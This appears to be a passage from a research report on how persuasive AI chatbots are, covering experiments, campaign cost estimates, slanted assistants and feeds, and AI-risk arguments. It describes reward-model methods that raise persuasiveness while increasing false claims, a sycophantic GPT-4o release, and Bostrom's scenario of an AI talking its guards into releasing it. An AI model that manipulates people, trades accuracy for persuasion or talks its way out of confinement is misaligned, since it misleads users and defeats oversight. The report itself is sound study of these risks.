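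A model's effect is the difference in final agreement between the people it talked to and a control group. An effect of 10 points means listeners moved a tenth of the way along the scale on average, not that 10% of them changed sides.

A 200-word message by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, shifted readers' views by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted views by 3.6 points more. The table compares the other ways of increasing the effect.

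| What changed | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the main training | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same estimated scale | 8.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Automatic choice of the most persuasive reply, in open Llama models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| The same automatic choice, in companies' own models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points |
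| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

Each tenfold increase in computing adds another 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. If that trend continued, doubling the 10.6-point effect of the best models would take several million times as much computing.

Even this trend is clear only among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies had trained by their own undisclosed methods, the gain per tenfold increase in computing was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Grok-3, for example, had about twelve times the estimated computing of GPT-4o but moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer version of GPT-4o.

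OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing. *Post-training*, the further training that a model gets after its main training, probably explains results like this. But the new post-training may also have made the model more capable in general. The comparison therefore suggests that a model can become more persuasive without an increase in scale, but not that it can do so without becoming more intelligent.

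Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect. The method that worked used a reward model, a second AI model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This is much like a campaign making several advertisements and airing the best, except that the choice is repeated at every turn.

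Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In the study's July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model increased a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose main training used an estimated 50 times as much computing. The companies' own models gained much less, perhaps because each model's replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

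A reward model is good at predicting what will persuade a listener, a skill that is part of cognitive sophistication. But adding one to a chatbot doesn't make it better at mathematics or planning. A fairly weak model can therefore acquire this skill separately, if its owner has enough records of past conversations.

The chatbots' instructions mattered about as much. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was 27% more effective than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Chatbots that appealed to the listener's moral values, or began by drawing out the listener's views as canvassers do in long doorstep conversations, did worse than those simply told to be persuasive. These methods may still work for human canvassers, because people may respond differently to sympathy from a machine.

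Personal information helped least. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using it, including training the reward model on each listener's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, and none added more than a point. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) treats personalisation as decisive, citing a study of 900 participants by Salvi and colleagues. In that study, GPT-4 with personal information had a success rate of 64.4%, and raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% over a human without such information. These figures appear to express the same result, since 64.4 to 35.6 is odds of 1.81 to 1. The comparison also includes any advantage GPT-4 had over humans before it received personal information. The *Science* experiments are better evidence on what personalisation adds, because they compared the same models with and without personal information, on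 far more people.

### More facts, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the successful methods worked largely by increasing *information density*, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. When they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The reward model also led the Llama models to make more claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

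Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the experimental conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models. Across instructions, the correlation between density and persuasion was 0.77, with a very wide interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but an instruction to use facts may also change the tone and length of a chatbot's replies, so the claims may not have caused all of the gain.

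More claims also meant more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

False claims seem to be a by-product of this kind of persuasion rather than the reason it works. The researchers told one Llama model to make up information, and it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive.

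The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. These chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. A persuader who doesn't care about accuracy can therefore be this persuasive by rewarding a chatbot for whatever moves people, without inventing a lie.

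### Newer models and campaign advertisements

The newest models in those experiments date from early 2025. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. They reached a different conclusion, arguing that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive.

Their first study, in August 2025, measured how many more people supported a position after a chatbot conversation or a campaign video than after a placebo, such as an unrelated video. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chatbots also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault had left the video on that issue blank, so Chen and colleagues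 instead used the effect of an advertisement from an earlier study, which was 5.9 points after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

The immigration result comes from comparing a conversation of about seven exchanges with a much shorter video. The chatbots had 1.5 times the effect of the video, and in the *Science* experiments a conversation with GPT-4.5 also had about 1.5 times the effect of a message written by the same model. The format could therefore explain the chatbots' whole advantage. But conversations with an older Claude model did no better than campaign videos in a similar 2025 study, so the format doesn't guarantee an advantage.

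The second study, in November 2025, tested newer models from three of the four companies, but it also changed the task. In August, each chatbot argued for a fixed position whatever the listener thought, whereas in November participants had to choose a side and the chatbot argued against it. Both studies tested Grok 4, whose effect fell from 18.8 points to 12.0 on immigration and from 12.7 to 10.7 on the minimum wage. The model had presumably not become worse at arguing, so comparing the two studies directly would be misleading.

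A fairer test compares how far each company's model was ahead of Grok 4. The table uses results on the minimum wage, where the November estimates are much more precise than those on immigration.

| Company | August model | Lead over Grok 4 | November model | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 points | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 points |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 points | Gemini 3 | 2.9 points |
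| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 points | GPT-5 | 3.8 points |

All three leads grew, as we would expect if newer models persuade better. But each of the underlying effects has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so the growth in each lead has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Only the growth in OpenAI's lead, 4.8 points, comes close to statistical significance. Grok 4 may also have been less suited to the new task than the other models were, which would have widened their leads even if they hadn't improved.

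The ranking of companies is harder to reconcile with the claim about general ability. The company xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, about twice the score of an OpenAI model released three months earlier. Yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model on immigration in August and the least persuasive overall in November.

The instructions Chen and colleagues gave a model mattered more than the choice of model. They reused the *Science* experiments' instruction to provide facts and found no benefit overall. In November it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. That 9.4-point fall is larger than the 6.9-point gap between the most and least persuasive models. The two GPT-5 figures are imprecise, with standard errors of 4.0 and 2.9 points, but GPT-4.1 had also done worse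 with the instruction in August, and those estimates are much more precise.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations on the use of ten persuasion strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The largest changes of opinion occurred in conversations where the chatbot urged the listener to act, for example by calling a representative, and GPT-5 did this most when it was not told to use facts. But the chatbots chose their own strategies, and they may have suggested a phone call only once the listener had begun to agree.

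This conflicts with the finding on information density, though perhaps less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was in a conversation, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims. The chatbots in the November study wrote about 757 words per conversation, so even those not given the instruction may have provided most of the facts people could use. If so, an instruction that adds information to one model's messages can make another model's messages only drier.

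### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Until recently, direct comparisons between AI and humans showed no clear difference in persuasiveness. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several of the estimates are for GPT-3. Most of the studies used single messages, where a chatbot can't benefit from replying quickly.

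Results varied a lot between the studies. Hölbling and colleagues analysed the type of model, format and topic together, but they estimated five effects from 12 data points, so the two results described here are unreliable. AI did better in conversations than in single messages. GPT-3 models also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which would be strange if capability were decisive.

Most humans in such studies were also not especially persuasive. For the experiments that Clark described, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for people who were. The experiments cover 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three of four studies, persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

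The researchers selected some of their persuaders through a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public. About the top tenth went on to face the AI. Another 56 persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time each and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

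| Persuader | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | About 13 to 14 points |

AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

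The human results are also some of the best evidence on how much persuasive talent varies between people. Tournament winners, who had beaten more than a thousand others, were only 2.5 points ahead of ordinary members of the public, and part of that gap may be due to their better pay and greater practice. Within each group, the typical spread between individuals was only about 0.7 points. Nobody stood out as far more persuasive than the rest. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI, though this may understate how good the very best were, because each person had a limited number of conversations and the method pulls such estimates towards the group's average.

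Coaching helped the debaters a little at most. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied their old conversations, with notes on how far each listener's views had shifted. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their gain of 1.0 point in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to about the debaters' speed and message length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write each message, averaging 54 words, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive and made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37. The difference in persuasiveness between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

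Across the groups of humans and versions of AI in the first two studies, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over humans. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor than the total, and listeners could barely tell a persuader who made many false claims from one who made few. However, the 89% figure is based on 13 group averages, which hide the variation between individual conversations. The limits also changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

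In the fourth study, persuaders tried to get participants to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 human canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI's lead of about 15 pence is not in doubt.

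Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can use their voice and appearance, but in the donation study they had to type. In Gerber and Green's New Haven experiment, a doorstep visit was more than fifteen times as persuasive as a mailer with the same content. The donation result is strong evidence about typed conversation, but it doesn't show that an AI would beat the same canvassers on a doorstep.

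In these experiments, the AI's persuasive effect showed no sign of growing rapidly as newer models came out. It was about 13 points in the first study, 14 in the second and 13 in the third, which took place around five months later and could include models released in the meantime. This is only rough evidence, because five months is a short period and the studies weren't designed to compare generations of models.

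### Speed, recall and intelligence

Coached debaters tied with a slowed-down AI, but whether this supports the importance of intelligence depends on what counts as intelligence. The AI had the same model and knowledge at both speeds, yet it lost nearly a third of its effect when the researchers limited its output. That part of its advantage came from delivering more material, as a printing press allows a pamphleteer to do.

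But the AI's speed came partly from faster thinking. A debater who takes 95 seconds over a message spends some of that time remembering facts and deciding which of them answer the listener's last point, and the AI does the equivalent almost instantly. Psychologists usually treat quick thinking as part of intelligence, and the Wonderlic test that Antonakis and colleagues gave to managers allows only twelve minutes. By that standard, the researchers took away some of the AI's mental ability along with its typing speed.

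Recall more plausibly counts as cognitive sophistication, because knowledge is part of it. At human speed, the AI matched people who had been paid to spend about 16 hours researching ten issues they chose. The AI needed no such preparation and could presumably have done about as well on hundreds of other issues, which no human debater knows enough to do. Still, the debaters could make up for most of this disadvantage on any one issue by reading about it.

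The AI showed no sign of unusual insight into what moves people. Its advantage over the debaters came mostly from writing more, and it lost its whole lead when it had to write as little as they did. If it had found arguments that no human would think of, it should have kept some of that lead. The experiment can't rule out such insight in a future model, or in one with a reward model trained on many more conversations.

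An organisation might be able to supply much of that volume of facts without AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign could give its volunteers a library of prepared paragraphs to paste from. Nobody has tested such a team against an AI. The team would be slower to answer an unexpected objection, but if facts persuade mainly by their number, it should close some of the gap with AI.

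### How long the effects last

In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the earlier study of a chatbot and a teacher's video, about 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. The periods are similar, so the share that lasts seems to vary with the issue or with how researchers measure opinion.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the contest with human experts by asking participants in the first three studies for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

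An AI conversation therefore kept about 14% of its effect, and its lead over humans shrank to 1.5 points. The researchers had not registered their plan for this follow-up in advance, but the result held when they allowed for people who didn't reply. The result is evidence against the idea that a flood of claims only overwhelms people for a moment, because the AI's effect should then have faded faster than the humans'. A lasting change of 1.9 points from a single conversation is also much too small to call brainwashing.

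Most of these participants had talked to a persuader only a few times. Repeated conversations might renew the effect before it fades, or people might stop responding once they have heard the main arguments. These experiments don't show which happens, and the answer matters more for a chatbot someone uses every day than for a single encounter with a campaign.

### What paid participants leave out

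Researchers paid everyone in the conversation experiments, so the results show whether people accept a message but hardly test whether they would take it in. Longer, denser conversations look better here than they might elsewhere, because participants have agreed to spend the time. Outside a survey, the 300-word replies that helped the AI beat the debaters may make people close the window.

Participants could stop after two exchanges, but most carried on, which suggests they didn't find the conversations unpleasant. But they had already chosen to do an online survey and expected to spend some minutes on it. People who avoid politics altogether are less likely to be in the sample, and they may respond differently if somebody gets them to listen.

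The experiments also gave each listener one persuader at a time, whereas in an election the other side's chatbot might cancel some of the effect. The persuaders were strangers, while friends, doctors and party members talk to people who already trust them. An advantage over unknown debaters may not hold against someone the listener has known for years.

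## How AI systems reach an audience and what it costs

Outside a paid experiment, a campaign must spend money to find voters and give them a reason to start a conversation with a chatbot, however well the chatbot argues. Chen and colleagues estimated this cost in a 2025 study that compared chatbots with campaign advertising on both of Zaller's steps.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

The study began with two survey experiments on 10,417 Americans. The first, in December 2024, compared a teacher's three-minute video with a chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their effects were about equally durable. On in-state tuition for illegal immigrants, each raised support by about 16 percentage points at first, of which about 7 points remained five weeks later. Half of the chatbots said they were AI and half posed as a human, which made no detectable difference.

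Political advertisements are usually much shorter than the teacher's video, so in March 2025 Chen and colleagues tested real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds against a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three issues.

| Position | Effect of chatbot | Effect of advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 12.5 points | 9.7 points |
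| For letting transgender people choose their restroom | 6.0 points | 9.8 points |

Averaged over the three issues, the two methods persuaded almost exactly the same share of people. On a finer five-point scale of agreement, the advertisements had a slightly larger effect, and the difference was statistically significant. The chatbot might have done better with different instructions than the ones it had, which came from the training of doorstep canvassers. It had to keep its replies under 60 words, listen and show compassion. The later *Science* experiments suggest that this approach works poorly for chatbots.

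### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues based the advertisement's cost on YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals told them that 1,000 views had cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. The lasting effect in the survey was about 5 percentage points. But participants had to watch the video and had been told to pay attention, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the effect would survive outside the survey. That leaves 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 views, which cost $100 at 5 cents each.

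To find people to talk to the chatbot, the researchers bought advertisements from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, then bought more that offered a $1 gift card for a conversation. They also worked out the cost of hiring people on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect, so persuading one person would take 20 conversations.

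| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements with a gift card | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone whose opinion on a policy is still different five weeks later, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote. The 5-point effect is close to the average for the three policy questions in the first experiment. The lasting effect on the tuition question alone was 7 points, and using that figure would lower every price in the table by the same proportion.

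Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the other spending went towards getting people to talk to it, so a campaign would save almost nothing if AI became free.

The chatbot was also hard to scale up. The advertisement with the gift card reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of all American adults saw the advertisement and responded at that rate, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 persuaded voters. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people. At an average effect of 0.05 percentage points, that would persuade 21,000 of them.

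Of the people who see the invitation to chat, 0.9% have a conversation and 5% of those change their minds, for an effect of 0.044 points per person. The video's assumed effect is 0.05 points per viewer. On these assumptions, a conversation is 100 times as persuasive as a video, but fewer than one in 100 people who see the invitation have a conversation, so the invitation and the video persuade about the same share of the people who see them.

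### Two assumptions that decide the ranking

The chatbot is cheaper in this calculation only because the advertisement is assumed to keep 1% of its survey effect and the chatbot 100%. The 1% is the lowest estimate from 12 academics and campaign professionals whom Chen and colleagues consulted; the median was 14% and the highest 60%. At 14%, the advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded voter, a small fraction of the chatbot's cost. The advertisement becomes cheaper than even the Prolific conversations if it keeps just over 2% of its survey effect.

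The price of a view matters as much. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, compared with the $50 that the professionals reported. At Google's prices, the advertisement would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded voter, even if only 1% of its effect remained.

Chen and colleagues chose the lowest estimate because experts tend to overestimate persuasion and campaign contact often has hardly any effect. Their 1% matches Hewitt and colleagues' estimate for campaign advertisements, and that study's simulation produced an even higher cost of $200 per vote. The advertisement may therefore cost $100 or more per persuaded voter, at least in the last weeks of an election.

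In that case the ranking depends on how much of its survey effect the chatbot keeps. It would lose its advantage over a $100 advertisement if conversations kept less than 48% of that effect for people recruited on Prolific, or less than 74% for those who came through the unpaid Meta advertisements. A conversation should keep more of its effect than an advertisement does, because someone who types a reply is at least paying attention, and not everyone with a video playing is. But half or three-quarters is a lot to keep. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that Prolific users were more willing to engage with the chatbot, or easier to persuade, than people recruited through Meta.

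In 59% of the Meta conversations from the gift-card campaign, the user wrote nothing and saw only the chatbot's greeting. The $53 price excludes these users but includes anyone who wrote even one message, whereas the typical survey participant wrote four. Counting only people who wrote at least two messages raises the price to about $73.

### What stronger models change

Chen and colleagues (2026) found that newer chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video on immigration. If the lasting effect of a conversation also rose by half, to 7.5 points, the price per persuaded voter would fall from between $48 and $74 to between $32 and $49. To match an advertisement's $7 per persuaded voter, a conversation would need a lasting effect of roughly 33 to 52 points. No chatbot has come near that in an experiment with typical listeners, even immediately after the conversation.

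The improvement since 2025 is also less clear than the comparison with videos suggests. On immigration, the four chatbots tested in August 2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 points, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March. On the minimum wage, they raised it by 13.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Claude, despite writing about twice as many words per conversation. The chatbots' lead over the video on immigration grew mainly because the August video raised support by 13.5 points, compared with 19.1 for the March advertisement. The two studies had different participants, so this comparison is rough, but it gives reason to doubt that better models explain the whole change.

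A cleverer system could reduce the cost more by persuading people to start a conversation. The unpaid Meta advertisements reached 14,523 accounts for about 1.4 cents each, but only 0.4% of those people wrote to the chatbot. With ten times as many replies, each conversation would cost 41 cents instead of $3.68, and each persuaded voter about $8. The system's skill would then increase how many people hear its arguments as well as how many accept them, much as al-Awlaki's talent made people want to copy his recordings. Nobody has shown that an AI system can raise the response rate that much, and people who need more coaxing to reply may also be harder to persuade.

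A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to recruit anyone. It would pay only the 5 cents for computing, or $1 per persuaded voter at a 5-point effect. That price is unrealistically low for a chatbot that merely slants its answers, because the 5 points come from conversations in which the chatbot openly argued for a position. Even so, already having an audience could reduce the cost far more than any plausible gain in persuasive skill.

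### People who already talk to chatbots

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, an interview with Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, reports that ChatGPT grew to that size from 1 billion weekly users in two months. Fry also claimed that people now make about a fifth as many search-like queries on ChatGPT as on Google. The audience figure and the search comparison both come from OpenAI, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the company has not explained how it made the comparison.

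Most of these people ask about things other than politics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that practical guidance, looking up information and help with writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 9% of American adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and about three-quarters said they never did.

More people turn to chatbots for political information during an election. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in Britain about the 2024 general election. They estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. In experiments, they also found that people learned about as much from ordinary chatbots as from searching the internet. The share of voters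 using chatbots this way is probably higher now, because ChatGPT's audience has grown several times over in the more than two years since the survey.

Even a small share of such an audience is a large number of people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users ask about a political issue one week, and that a slant in the answers changes the opinion of one in 200 of them. The slant would change the opinions of 300,000 people, over five times as many as the gift-card advertisement could persuade if half of American adults saw it.

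### Assistants with a slant

Several experiments have tested whether an assistant can change opinions while it appears to be helping with something else. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set to favour one side when it suggested how to continue a sentence. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, as did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

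In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this to political issues such as the death penalty, with 2,582 participants. Again people's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice the bias. Suggestions that appeared while people were writing influenced them more than reading similar text did. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect.

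*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of a chatbot. They gave opinions on little-known political topics and decided how a mayor should divide spare money between services such as education and public safety. Their answers moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it opposed their own party. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected.

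All three studies measured opinions soon after a single session, so they don't show whether months of slanted help would add up to a larger effect or whether users would eventually notice. Opinions on unfamiliar topics are also easier to influence than a choice between parties. But the participants had a task to finish and didn't need to be interested in hearing an argument. An assistant can therefore reach people who would never click on an invitation to discuss immigration.

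### Changing what people see on X

A platform can also influence its users without writing anything. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and reordered the rest. Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Altogether, 4,965 people completed the experiment.

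Among the 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching raised an index of all the questions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. That is larger than the effect of the best doorstep conversations in Kalla and Broockman's 2020 study, though the two studies asked different questions. Switching did not change party allegiance or feelings about the two parties.

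To see why, Gauthier and colleagues compared the posts that the two feeds showed to the same people. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. News organisations accounted for 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the other, while political activists accounted for 27%, compared with 22%. The algorithmic feed also showed more entertainment and more posts with many likes and comments.

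Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Participants who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept much the same opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think the main reason is that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and people keep following these accounts after switching. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, since its participants had already used the algorithm for years.

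The people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways that affected the result. They were older and more educated, and used X more for news. The difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones, such as a stronger wish to control what one reads. The positive result also comes from only 1,206 people. It seems to be due mainly to Republicans and independents, while the views of Democrats hardly changed. This fits the evidence from radio that propaganda works best on people who already lean towards it.

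The experiment also doesn't show that Elon Musk, who bought the platform in 2022, tilted the feed on purpose. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016. An algorithm that promotes whatever gets the most reactions could have a political slant that nobody chose. But whoever runs the platform can change the algorithm at any time without telling users or researchers.

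### Who controls the audience

The owner of a chatbot or a feed can use a single update to change what hundreds of millions of people see. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days after complaints. The change was a mistake, but a deliberate political slant would have reached the same people just as quickly. Owners can also sell access to their audience. OpenAI announced in 2026 that a trial of advertising in ChatGPT had reached annualised revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. When it introduced the advertisements, it promised to keep them away from political topics and not to let them influence answers.

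Governments can pressure the companies that own AI systems. China's 2023 rules for public AI services require output to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order covers only government purchases, but a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model. A government that controlled a popular chatbot would have an audience without having to attract one, much as Hitler gained control of German radio by taking office.

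Someone can also take control of a system by altering it without permission. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors who took over a system people trust for political information could quickly run a mass persuasion campaign and aim it at particular groups. Such an intruder would need to be good at breaking in or getting hired, but would not need unusual skill at persuasion. Someone who alters a freely available model on their own computer gains no audience by doing so.

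The Grok incident lasted only hours because anybody could see that the replies were absurd. A subtler change would be harder to spot, particularly in private conversations. Researchers can question a chatbot from test accounts and compare its answers over time, but they might miss a slant that appeared only for certain users.

Rival systems limit what an owner can do, because dissatisfied users can leave and one company's slant may offset another's. Google's Gemini, a large competitor to ChatGPT, had 950 million monthly users by July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). But a monthly figure includes people who open an app only once a month. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined. If that is right, many users rarely see a second chatbot's answer. Competition also does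 little against a slant that users don't notice, or one that several companies share because the same government requires it.

Distrust could protect people in two ways, by making them reject what a chatbot tells them or by making them stop using it. The evidence that it makes them reject what they're told is weak. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, people who knew they were talking to an AI were persuaded as much as people who thought it was human, and in the experiments with writing assistants a warning about bias made no difference. A general suspicion of machines doesn't help people identify which answers are slanted. Quitting the chatbot is more effective, and the owner loses customers. An owner with a valuable business therefore has a reason to avoid getting caught, though it may lose few users if they agree with the slant, and a government or an intruder may not care about the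 losses.

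## Persuasion in assessments of harm from advanced AI

People of ordinary ability have persuaded millions when they had a large audience or an organisation behind them. Writers on AI risk draw opposite conclusions from this. Some argue that extra intelligence would make an AI little more persuasive, because most unsuccessful persuaders failed for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Others argue that an AI would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerously persuasive, because one that merely matched a successful demagogue could do as much damage.

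Both claims can be true of a persuader whose audience is fixed. The two sides disagree about whether a persuader can use intelligence to gain reach and organisation. If so, an AI that started with neither could gain both, and the careers of demagogues suggest what it could do next. Otherwise, the danger depends mostly on who already controls large audiences.

### How intelligence could win an audience

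The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, along with skills such as strategy and hacking. He suggests three uses for it: recruiting human supporters, talking its guards into releasing it if it is confined, and persuading states or organisations to adopt a policy. None of these requires a mass audience at the start. Bostrom also argues that an AI good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the other skills that way, so starting as a poor persuader would not hold it back for long. This assumes that persuasion keeps improving with intelligence, which his critics dispute.

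Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2020 that persuasion tools could become much stronger well before AI matched humans in general. These tools included chatbots, feeds that choose what people read, and "coaches" that advise someone what to say next to a particular listener. They could learn from millions of conversations with similar people, while human propagandists get slow and unreliable feedback. He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too.

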